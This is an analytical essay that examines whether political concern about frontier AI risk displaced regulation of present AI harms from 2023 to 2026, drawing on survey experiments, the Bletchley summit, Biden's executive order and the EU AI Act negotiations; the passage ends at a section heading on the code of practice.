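# Did Concern About Frontier AI Risk Displace Regulation of Present Harms? The Policy Record from 2023 to 2026

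## The claim that frontier risk crowds out present harms, and how policy events can test it

Since 2023, public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence has covered two kinds of harm. Present harm is what AI systems already do to people, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, wrongful identification, fraud and intimate deepfakes. Frontier risk is possible large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Researchers had worked on both for years, but frontier risk entered mainstream politics in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google, mainly to be free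 to criticise it, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

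Within weeks, critics made the displacement claim, which is that policy attention to frontier risk reduces regulation of present harms below what it would otherwise have been. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained in June 2023 that people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. *Nature*'s editors wrote the same month that talk of AI destroying humanity "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, singles out their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, gave the version that is easiest to test when she said that October that ranking hypothetical existential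 harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, shared campaigners' worry that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* includes a similar warning from the House of Lords that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. That warning is also some evidence against crowding out, since a legislature that issues it has evidently not lost sight of present harms.

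Later versions of the claim added arguments about funding and motive. In September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They pointed to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also noted that an Open Philanthropy fellowship had placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that Open Philanthropy had resources and access, but not that Heinrich's office dropped any work on discrimination or fraud as a result. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and describes talk of future risks as a corporate defence against regulation. Cigarette companies responded to damaging science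 by sowing doubt and calling for more research, whereas AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, fill the debate with possible future dangers. A company could pursue such a strategy and still fail, so evidence about motive doesn't show whether regulation was affected.

### The finite-attention argument

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in *Noema* magazine in July 2023, gives the fullest account of how displacement would work. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a danger as dramatic as extinction can capture their collective focus. They expected other issues to lose attention and resources, both within AI policy (privacy, biased decisions, the effects on workers) and in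 areas such as climate change and migration.

They also argue that rules written with superintelligence in mind may suit present problems badly, a concern that doesn't depend on time being scarce. Limits on the open release of models and training data make sense to someone who fears an autonomous AI beyond human control, but the same limits could obstruct efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. They think that giving priority to extinction risk weakens work on known harms, but that the reverse isn't true.

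Even if attention is finite, concern about frontier AI need not crowd out work on present harms. The hours a parliament gives to frontier AI might come out of transport or farm policy instead. Attention might also spill over, if a politician who starts worrying about AI and bioweapons ends up hearing about AI and hiring. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they accept that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers towards AI safety. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, think spillover likely but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias would, on some models of existential risk, do nothing to reduce that risk. So the displacement claim may hold only in some places.

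### What displacement would look like

"Attention" is too vague a word to test. At least four different things could suffer: agenda time, such as hearings, speeches and summit sessions; money and institutions, including a public body's remit (the subjects a government tells it to work on); legal text, meaning the duties and bans in a statute or order; and the dates when those duties take effect. One can suffer without the others. For example, a law can keep every clause on discrimination, but postponing it can leave people without that protection for years.

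| What could suffer | If frontier risk displaces present harms | If the two are independent | If they support each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda time | Time on present harms falls as time on frontier risk rises | Time on present harms follows its own course | Time on both rises, with one subject leading into the other |
| Money and institutions | Staff, budgets or remits move from present harms to frontier risk | Frontier bodies get new money and older bodies keep theirs | New bodies or budgets cover both |
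| Legal text | Lawmakers weaken duties on present harms in exchange for frontier duties | Each set of duties changes for its own reasons | One bill or coalition carries both |
| Dates of application | Present-harm duties wait so that frontier duties can go first | Each date depends on its own preparations | Shared preparation brings both forward |

Measuring attention by its share can mislead. If a legislature triples its hearings on AI and gives half of them to frontier risk, the share left for present harms shrinks while the number of hearings on them grows.

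A harder problem is that even a perfect match with the displacement column would show only the order of events, not that one caused another. The claim compares what happened with what would have happened had nobody raised frontier risk, which nobody can observe. New rules on present harms after 2023 don't refute displacement either, because there might have been more of them without the extinction debate. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also raised interest in every aspect of AI at once, which could easily hide a modest crowding-out effect.

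Protections against present harm can shrink for reasons other than concern about frontier risk. One is deregulation. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration began dismantling Biden-era AI policy as a barrier to innovation and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. Another is police demand for facial recognition, which exists regardless of beliefs about superintelligence. A government may also deliberately send frontier risk to one forum because others already handle discrimination; the British organisers of the Bletchley Park summit gave roughly this reason for its focus. Optimism can crowd out present harms too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, counts ten industry representatives among sixteen witnesses. Senators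 largely accepted their broad promises of future benefits, and the analysis concludes that this emphasis sidelined current harms.

A record of who made a change and what reasons they gave at the time would be better evidence of cause. So would a record of a bargain in which one side gave up a duty on present harms to win one on frontier risk. A government's loss of interest in frontier risk can also test the claim. If concern about frontier risk was holding back action on present harms, that action should then increase, unless the government opposes AI regulation in general.

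### Early evidence from policy

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a review that Erich Grunewald wrote in late 2023, the first serious attempt to check the claim against events. Grunewald's main evidence was Biden's executive order of that October, the one major piece of Western AI policy to appear since the spring. He reasoned that if frontier risk had distracted the order's drafters, one might have expected them to ignore present harms, but the order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, electoral interference and workers' rights. He saw the Bletchley summit as weaker evidence in favour of the claim, since an international meeting would naturally favour global risks.

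The remaining four strands were Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. None showed a clear general loss for present harms, although in his statistical model interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright.

This is useful evidence against the crudest form of the claim, but weaker evidence against the careful form, which says only that present harms received less than they otherwise would have. An order could cover present harms and still be compatible with some displacement. Bills are also limited evidence, because introducing one takes little effort. Grunewald disclosed that he works in AI governance and is closer to the frontier-risk camp, and he wrote when there was very little policy to examine.

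By 2025 Swoboda and colleagues had another case, from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. His stated reasons included the burden on the state's AI companies and the bill's failure to cover smaller, specialised systems. Of these bills, only the ones on present harms became law. But the vetoed bill had still taken up legislators' time, and we can't tell from the outcome how they would otherwise have used it.

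### What the public worries about

The best-controlled evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The first study (February 2024) and the third (June 2024) surveyed 3,000 and 4,800 Americans. The second (May 2024) surveyed 3,000 people, split evenly between Britain and the United States.

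Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group judged more likely than existential ones. In the first study, concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose a little.

One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of conventional significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third study found a change of +0.11 (P = 0.45). Those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the second study's, at least among Americans (the third study had no British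 participants).

These experiments are weak evidence about legislators, because a survey participant can rate every risk highly, while a committee chair with limited time has to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, but the displacement claim concerns years of lobbying, funding and summits. Public worry may also have little influence on policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public about AI, argues that elites and institutions largely determine policy when voters don't treat an issue as pressing. When the experiments appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, similarly distinguished individual opinion from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and thought the worry about coalitions had not come true either, because the AI safety and AI ethics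 camps had often benefited from each other since the Biden order.

### Counts of official attention

A direct test would count how much legislators say and write about each kind of risk, before and after spring 2023. The closest counts for the United States are snapshots. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each document's coverage of 24 risk categories as absent, a brief mention, or "good", which meant that it included explicit governance measures. Migineishvili and colleagues applied the same categories by hand to reports from 18 state committees on AI. The comparison below covers the categories that are most clearly either frontier risks or present harms.

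| Risk category | Federal documents mentioning it (of 684) | Federal documents with good coverage | State reports mentioning it (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12%) | 32 | 50% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 0% |

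Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, but they cover the two in detail almost equally often. Loss of control, the scenario critics complain about most, rarely appears. These figures probably understate federal protection against present harms, because the collection mostly leaves out general laws, such as civil-rights statutes, that apply to AI without naming it. A minor bill also counts as much as a major executive order. MIT, which runs the underlying mapping project, warns that the automated scoring tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance-related language. Above all, the federal count combines six years into one total, so it can't show whether attention to one kind of risk grew at the other's expense.

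The state reports are better evidence, because nearly all date from 2023 or later and they barely mention frontier risk. If concern about frontier risk were the main obstacle to serious work on present harms, these committees should have done that work well. Instead, Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks across sectors, and often made vague recommendations. Eighteen advisory reports can't settle the question, but in these, something other than that concern kept the discussion of present harms shallow.

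Extinction did not dominate the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of media coverage, ranks existential risk fifth of six types of AI risk worldwide, well behind societal and legal risks.

The evidence on change over time comes from parliaments. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared how speakers framed AI in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024, a period that covers the debate before and after ChatGPT. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. According to CAIS's summary, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they found that the parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable, even after ChatGPT. (This CAIS is a German internet research centre, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety.)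 That finding is difficult to reconcile with a wholesale turn from present harms to frontier risk in how the parliament talked about AI, though the law itself could still contain concessions even if the language in documents stayed stable.

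## Autumn 2023: the Bletchley Park summit, Harris's London speech and Biden's executive order

On 7 September 2023 the British government renamed its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 9 September it closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on bias and on openness about the algorithms public bodies use. The news site The Record reported both changes in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Together they look like a clear case of concern about frontier AI displacing work on present harms.

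### The taskforce and the ethics board

In June, before the taskforce was renamed, the UK government promised in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would both conduct safety research and help seize the technology's opportunities. The new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, emphasised risk. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that more capable AI could worsen threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that without neutral evaluators companies would be "marking their own homework". Its seven advisers included three national security officials and one family doctor. Its partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement in May, and a smaller nonprofit whose founders would help the taskforce develop "social evaluations".

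Five days later the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair. Baroness Harding was struck that his board had no ethicist, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Hogarth replied that the taskforce was only 11 weeks old and would appoint more advisers. He had chosen to tackle national security risks first while starting to build capacity in other areas, and called this "a sequencing challenge".

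In a written answer to Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, the minister Viscount Camrose (2023) explained the ethics board's closure by saying that its members' fixed terms had ended in September and that the centre would continue its work with a wider pool of experts. People who had worked there described a longer decline. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the centre was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government wasn't "invested in what we were doing". A former board member said that central government had made little use of the centre's standard for disclosing public-sector algorithms, and that ministers had not promoted it in their AI white paper. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the closure but said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

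No record shows that ministers closed the board because of the taskforce. Most of the decline the former official described happened before frontier risk entered mainstream politics. The white paper that passed over the disclosure standard was published in March 2023, only a week after the open letter calling for a pause. On this account, the centre would probably have struggled anyway.

There is better evidence that the two competed for staff. According to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), board members at their last meeting, on 5 September, worried about staffing for the work on algorithmic transparency "given the ongoing AI Summit and Taskforce surge". They also asked the visiting minister how the centre's work would survive "competing priorities on AI within the Department". By then, staff had taken on several other jobs, including support for the summit and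 the government's reply to a Lords inquiry into language models. The minutes are good evidence because insiders were describing the pressure as it happened, but they do not show that any project was cancelled. At the same meeting, staff confirmed that a grant competition for ways to reduce bias in AI would open on 16 October, and said they were updating guidance on AI in recruitment.

At the Lords hearing, Lawrence also compared the taskforce's £100 million, which he said would last five years, with a national research budget of about £7 billion a year. He was baffled that existing investments, such as the £30 million the government had announced for a hub on responsible AI, had received so little notice. He didn't say that the taskforce had taken the hub's money.

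### What the summit covered

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, limited the summit's scope to two dangers from frontier models: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. Officials wrote that this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, which they thought other processes could handle better. They pointed to the March white paper at home and to international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights.

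This division of labour was reasonable if the other processes were strong, but the domestic one was not strong. The white paper proposed five principles for existing regulators. Ministers told Parliament on 19 September, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that they would respond to the consultation on the white paper later in the year to take account of the summit's outcomes. They were therefore waiting for a summit that had set bias aside before responding on the domestic process responsible for it. This is a small piece of evidence for displacement in timing, although ministers might also have had good reasons to coordinate the two.

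Britain was also reluctant to legislate on frontier risk. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement on 26 October, then said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" as a point of principle. He offered a new AI Safety Institute, with a remit running from bias to the most extreme risks, but no new law. If the prime minister opposed early regulation in general, concern about extinction need not explain why Britain had no law on biased hiring tools. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. This argument is much stronger for future models than for biased hiring tools, whose faults researchers had studied for years.

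The summit programme included present harms. Delegates spent the first day in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. Three of the risk sessions covered misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's integration into society. The programme, which the UK government released on 16 October, listed election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality under this session.

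Fear of extinction did not dominate the summit's conclusions. In the published session notes, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, though nobody could rule it out for future ones. The group on society, led by the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake, concluded that existing frontier AI was already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group wanted governments to clarify how existing privacy and liability rules apply to AI.

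Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" concerns about human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called work on these risks "especially urgent". Their plans for present harms and frontier risks differed more than this wording. The governments set themselves an agenda for frontier risk of shared scientific research, risk-based national policies and tools for testing models, while for present harms they welcomed work in other forums.

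The practical results followed the same pattern. Governments agreed to support a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some agreed with companies on state-led testing of new models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks, and that the two aims were "not mutually exclusive". But the government, as host, had an interest in presenting the meeting as balanced, and the summary contains no comparable new commitment on discrimination.

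More than 100 organisations and individuals objected to the summit before it began. In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, they called it a "closed door event" too focused on "remote 'existential risks'". They named harms such as algorithmic firing, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and discredited predictive policing. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter with two digital-rights groups. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

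The signatories were largely right about this meeting. The organisers had openly chosen a narrow subject and a short guest list. It's harder to show that this choice did any harm elsewhere. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis from that November, comes closest to explaining how it could have, though it doesn't identify a measure that governments dropped. It argues that technology companies had helped turn the debate towards catastrophe, and that their involvement was useful, because rules need their support, but also hindered deeper work on misinformation, copyright and elections.

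The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October, is only weak evidence that concern about frontier risk did not displace regulation of present harms. The Act regulates social media and search services, and it made sharing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime in England and Wales. But ministers had published a draft in May 2021, well before ChatGPT, and Parliament had nearly finished with the bill by the autumn of 2023. If concern about frontier risk displaces any laws, they are most likely to be ones that nobody has started writing.

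### Harris's speech at the embassy

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, attended the summit only on its second day. On the first she spoke at the American embassy in London, where she challenged the meaning its organisers had given to "safety". She began by accepting that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. Then, according to the White House transcript, she asked whether other harms were not "existential" to the people who suffered them:

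- an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes
- a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition

Harris asked the same question about democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

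Harris also announced several measures. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) listed a US AI Safety Institute, whose planned work included guidance on algorithmic discrimination as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. It also listed a draft policy on the government's own use of AI, an effort to counter fraudulent calls that use cloned voices, and a commitment of more than $200 million from ten foundations for AI in the public interest. The foundations' priorities included democracy and rights, workers, and transparency.

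The frontier summit gave Harris an international audience and arguably gave present harms a platform. Sunak told her that evening that the speech was "incredibly significant". But the summit probably didn't produce the measures. Biden had ordered the policy on government AI two days earlier as part of a wider programme, and the foundations' total may have included grants they would have made anyway. Harris had also met civil rights, labour and consumer leaders about AI in July, so her interest predated the summit.

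The other reading is that American officials saw an imbalance and set out to correct it, and there is direct evidence for this. A White House official said in a background briefing that "many voices" wanted governments to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Harris used her visit to Britain to argue for acting on harms "happening here and now" too. So the critics' worry had reached the top of the American government. But the official described an imbalance in the debate and did not identify any protection that people had lost because of it.

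Both readings can be true, and together they count against a simple version of the finite-attention argument. Richards and colleagues expected a danger as dramatic as extinction to capture collective attention, but the focus on extinction prompted Harris to describe wrongful arrest and deepfakes in the same terms. Some people in Britain even complained of displacement in the other direction. *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023), a Reuters report, describes suspicions that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit. Harris had invited some research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might have had to leave Bletchley early, and one London AI founder said this undermined "the core focus here".

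### What the executive order required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October. It is better evidence than speeches and declarations, which are not binding, because it gave instructions to the whole federal government. Grunewald's review, written soon afterwards, relied mainly on the order's coverage of both present harms and frontier risks. The comparison also depends on how strong the measures were, because an instruction to write guidance protects people less than an enforceable duty does.

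The order's firmest duty on companies concerned frontier risk. Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Developers had to report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected them against attack
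- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies still didn't need permission to train a model, and the order did not stop them from releasing one that had done badly in tests.

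The order was broader on present harms but relied on softer instruments. Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation in the opening paragraph, ahead of national security. Four of his eight guiding principles dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and in later sections he turned these into tasks for officials. The Labor Secretary was to publish best practices for employers and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The housing department was to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law and report on AI in criminal justice. The standards agency NIST was to write guidelines for judging one technique for protecting personal data. Biden could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade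 Commission, to use their existing powers.

The strongest protection against present harm came through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies. OMB published a draft policy on the day of Harris's speech, received 208 written comments, and issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Agencies had to identify which of their AI uses affected people's rights or safety and follow minimum practices for them, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). "Rights-impacting" AI broadly meant systems whose output was a main basis for decisions with serious effects on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. OMB presumed that a wide range of employment uses were rights-impacting, according to Mondaq's *White House Finalizes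 AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies* (2024).

An agency that hadn't adopted the practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. This was a stronger sanction than any the order attached to frontier models. But the memo covered only the risks from agencies' own use of AI (Crowell & Moring, *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, 2024), so it did nothing for job applicants rejected by a private employer's software.

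| Who had to act | On frontier risk | On present harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Report on training, security and test results for the largest models | No comparable new duty, though existing civil rights and consumer law applied |
| Federal agencies | Build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and other threats | Adopt minimum practices for rights-impacting AI or stop using it |
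| Officials writing guidance | Guidelines for red-team testing | Best practices for employers, and guidance on hiring and tenant screening |
| Independent regulators | Encouraged to assess risks to critical infrastructure | Encouraged to use existing powers against fraud and discrimination |

A supporter of the displacement claim could fairly cite the first row, because the substantial new duty Biden imposed on AI developers was meant to address frontier risk.

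The more likely explanation is that a president has limited power to act without Congress. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information relevant to national defence, but no equally convenient statute let him write new rules for private hiring software. The legal gap was also smaller in hiring and lending, because employers and lenders who used AI already had to obey laws against discrimination, whereas developers of frontier models had no general duty to give the government information. Federal contractors are a partial exception, because presidents can attach conditions to government contracts. Biden asked only for guidance for contractors, but it covered non-discrimination rules they already had to follow.

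The frontier debate also does not deserve credit for the memo. In the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Shalanda Young cites Biden's order alongside the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, both of which Congress passed before 2023. Some version of the policy was therefore likely without any talk of extinction, although the order gave it a deadline and a much larger audience.

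Not every critic focused on present harms saw the order as a defeat, as Narayanan's change of mind shows. Biden had advanced both agendas in the same order, which left both vulnerable when the next president revoked it in January 2025.

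## The EU AI Act: negotiation in 2023, the code of practice in 2025 and amendment in 2026

The European Union began writing its AI law well before frontier risk entered mainstream politics. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by use. The proposal would have banned a few uses, imposed few rules on most others, and placed strict duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education or policing, or as safety parts of regulated products. This design fitted badly with models that people can use for almost anything. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that members of the European Parliament were already debating such models in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's release that November made the question of how to regulate them urgent. In December 2022 the Council,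 which represents the member states, proposed extending some high-risk duties to these models but left the hard questions for later. Parliament went further in June 2023 with a text that would have required developers of "foundation models" (the final Act calls them general-purpose AI models) to show regulators the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

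Most of those are present harms, so the later fight over foundation models was not only about frontier risk. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, wanted strict rules for models partly because bias in a model can carry over to many applications built on it.

### The November deadlock

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the text in closed negotiations called trilogues. On 10 November 2023 France and Germany asked the others to withdraw the planned rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Italy sided with France and Germany, and the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They feared that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the talks for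 Parliament, called foundation models the "most difficult" remaining issue, according to a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, titled *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

Shortly before the final trilogue, the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry policy blog, wrote in *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn't Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate* that talks had recently focused "almost exclusively" on foundation models, leaving too little time for the bans and the high-risk rules. If so, present harms had lost agenda time. An official who attended the final trilogue gave the complaint some support in Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation based on more than 100 internal Council documents. The official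 recalled that negotiators talked all night and were exhausted by the time they turned to the bans at six in the morning.

But Spain, which held the Council's presidency and negotiated for the member states, had put off settling the bans before the deadlock began. In a note of 17 October (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), the presidency planned only to "align" positions on bans and policing that month and to bring compromise texts to the December meeting. Minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained also show governments' ambassadors still arguing over the bans on 15 and 29 November, when foundation models had supposedly taken over the negotiations.

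Negotiators also spent substantial time on the bans at the end. The final trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and broke off after 22 hours, with the model rules provisionally settled. Negotiators met again on Friday for about 15 hours, from 9am until shortly before midnight, and spent the day on bans and national security, according to the news service Agence Europe.

More time might not have strengthened the bans. The Disruptive Competition Project wanted them narrower, objecting, for example, that a ban on sorting people by biometric data would cover software that estimates users' ages to protect children. The dispute that used up the time arose because governments were protecting their companies, not because anyone feared extinction, although there would have been no dispute if Parliament hadn't wanted rules for models.

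### Who weakened the bans

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models. Developers of the most capable models, identified by a training threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, would have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against attack. The Council "seemed to have the upper hand" on Friday, when the talks turned to bans and security.

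A trade would explain why Parliament won on models but lost ground on bans. Tudorache had said that the main disputes were "interlinked". The published accounts don't describe such a trade, but the October note allows a rough check because it records what the presidency was aiming for before the deadlock. If Parliament conceded on bans to save the model rules, the final bans should be weaker than those in the October plan.

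| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency's plan, October 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban with exceptions, including suspects in 32 types of crime | Ban without exceptions | Ban with exceptions, including 16 types of crime | Ban with exceptions, including 16 types of crime |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Two options, the narrower a ban only at work and in education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
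| Sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | No ban | Ban, except for therapy | Ban for three traits, unless linked to a crime | Ban for more traits, including race, with an exception for police |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | High-risk, no ban | Ban | Ban on restricting rights solely because of an AI prediction | Ban on some predictions, such as those from personality traits |
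| Mass scraping of facial images | No ban | Ban | Member states open to a ban | Ban |

The final bans are mostly about as strong as those in the October plan, and sometimes a little stronger. They are clearly stronger than those the Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT. During the December talks, the Council pushed to allow live facial recognition for more types of crime. Its draft, which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List*, listed 19, and Parliament got this back down to 16. In *EU AI Act* (2023), the digital-rights network EDRi is scathing about the policing exemptions but accepts that the conditions on facial recognition are narrower than member states had wanted.

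National security is the exception. In October the presidency had suggested softening the Council's exemption, for example with wording closer to the EU treaties. But governments got a broad exemption that applies whoever carries out the work, including private companies. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. France had wanted the exemption since long before the dispute over the model rules, although a trade could still explain Parliament's loss. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs".

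Among other governments, Spain already used predictive policing and called it "an important tool", and Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic agreed. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. Pressure from member states also took policing and migration out of the ban on emotion recognition, according to *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, an analysis by Access Now, another digital-rights group. A little-known body of police officials from the member states also worked to weaken the safeguards (Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*).

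The timing helped these governments. Spain's presidency was about to end and European elections were due in June, so a failed negotiation could have delayed the Act by a year or more. The Council pressed Parliament to accept a package "extremely close to the Council position", as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) reported. Tudorache supported the Council's demands for at least a time, according to Henning, but his fellow lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed them.

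Police demand and a deadline therefore explain the weakened bans better than concern about frontier risk does. France's position is also hard to reconcile with the displacement claim, because France led the resistance both to binding rules for the most capable models and to limits on police surveillance, rather than giving up one to get the other.

### Large-scale discrimination in the code of practice

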